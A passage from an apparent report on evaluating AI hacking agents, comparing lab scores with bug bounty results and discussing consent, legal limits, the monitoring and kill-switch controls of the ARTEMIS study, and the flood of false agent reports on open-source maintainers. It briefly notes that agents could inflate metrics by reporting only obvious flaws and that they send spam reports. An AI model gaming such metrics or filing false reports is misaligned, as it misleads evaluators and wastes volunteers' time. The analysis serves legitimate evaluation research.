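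None of these percentages can be compared with a lab success rate. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 99% for XBOW and four other agents on XBOW's set of lab challenges. Those scores are the share of attempted challenges that an agent solved. The 49% is the share of all reports that were valid, and it leaves out every website where the agent searched and found nothing to report. An agent could raise that figure by reporting only the most obvious flaws.

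Leaderboard positions are even harder to interpret. As CyberScoop explains, HackerOne awards reputation points for the number and complexity of the flaws a participant finds, so an agent that can search thousands of websites has an advantage over a person with the same skill. People also choose XBOW's targets, helped by software that ranks websites by how promising they look. In July 2026, FireCompass announced that its agent had reached third place in the US at a cost of about $5,000 a month, but on a leaderboard filtered to businesses and web applications. Lab rankings have no such filters, and no one has published comparable lab scores and comparable bounty results for the same set of agents.

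### Consent, legal limits and willing organisations

Many researchers test agents only in the lab because they don't have permission to test them on live systems. *PentestEval* excluded other organisations' working systems and real users. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* used only educational challenges, to avoid damaging real systems. Fang and colleagues said they built isolated websites partly to avoid the risk of breaking the law.

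The university in the ARTEMIS study had a policy that protected testers who followed its rules. The policy prohibited destructive actions, and the researchers ruled out phishing and attacks on outside companies such as cloud providers. Even an ordinary scan can overload an important service, so a researcher watched every agent in real time. The team could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. An ethics board approved the study, and the professionals agreed to have their screens recorded. No tester went outside the permitted network or did anything the rules classed as unsafe.

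A bug bounty programme permits testing only within its own rules, which an agent may misread. One programme removed XBOW because the rules didn't allow automatic scanners. HackerOne would like more organisations to accept agents, and it earns more when more people and agents take part. Its co-founder Prins, in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, advises organisations to judge a report by its quality rather than by how it was produced.

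Bad reports take up the time of people who never agreed to be part of a study. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), checking one report can take a volunteer two to eight hours. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bounty programme after estimating that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined, and the company now uses an AI agent to sort them. Labs don't penalise false reports, so training in them does little to discourage agents from making them.

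The need for consent also limits the results to systems whose owners volunteer, and nobody can tell from these alone how agents would do on others. Organisations that invite attacks usually have staff to handle the reports, and other testers may already have found their easiest flaws. A small company with no security staff is less likely to volunteer and may be easier to attack. The university's systems could be easier to attack than most, since a research department often has many old and experimental machines.

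A live test is also hard to repeat. The university repaired all the flaws before Lin and colleagues published their results, so researchers can't test newer agents on the same network. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, suggest keeping a fixed set of lab tasks for comparisons over time and adding a changing set based on recent CVEs and current contests. That would keep the tests up to date, but they still wouldn't include the forgotten passwords of a working network. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of live environments that researchers can run repeatedly. Running the same agents on the original and the copy would directly measure how much a lab score changes on live hosts.
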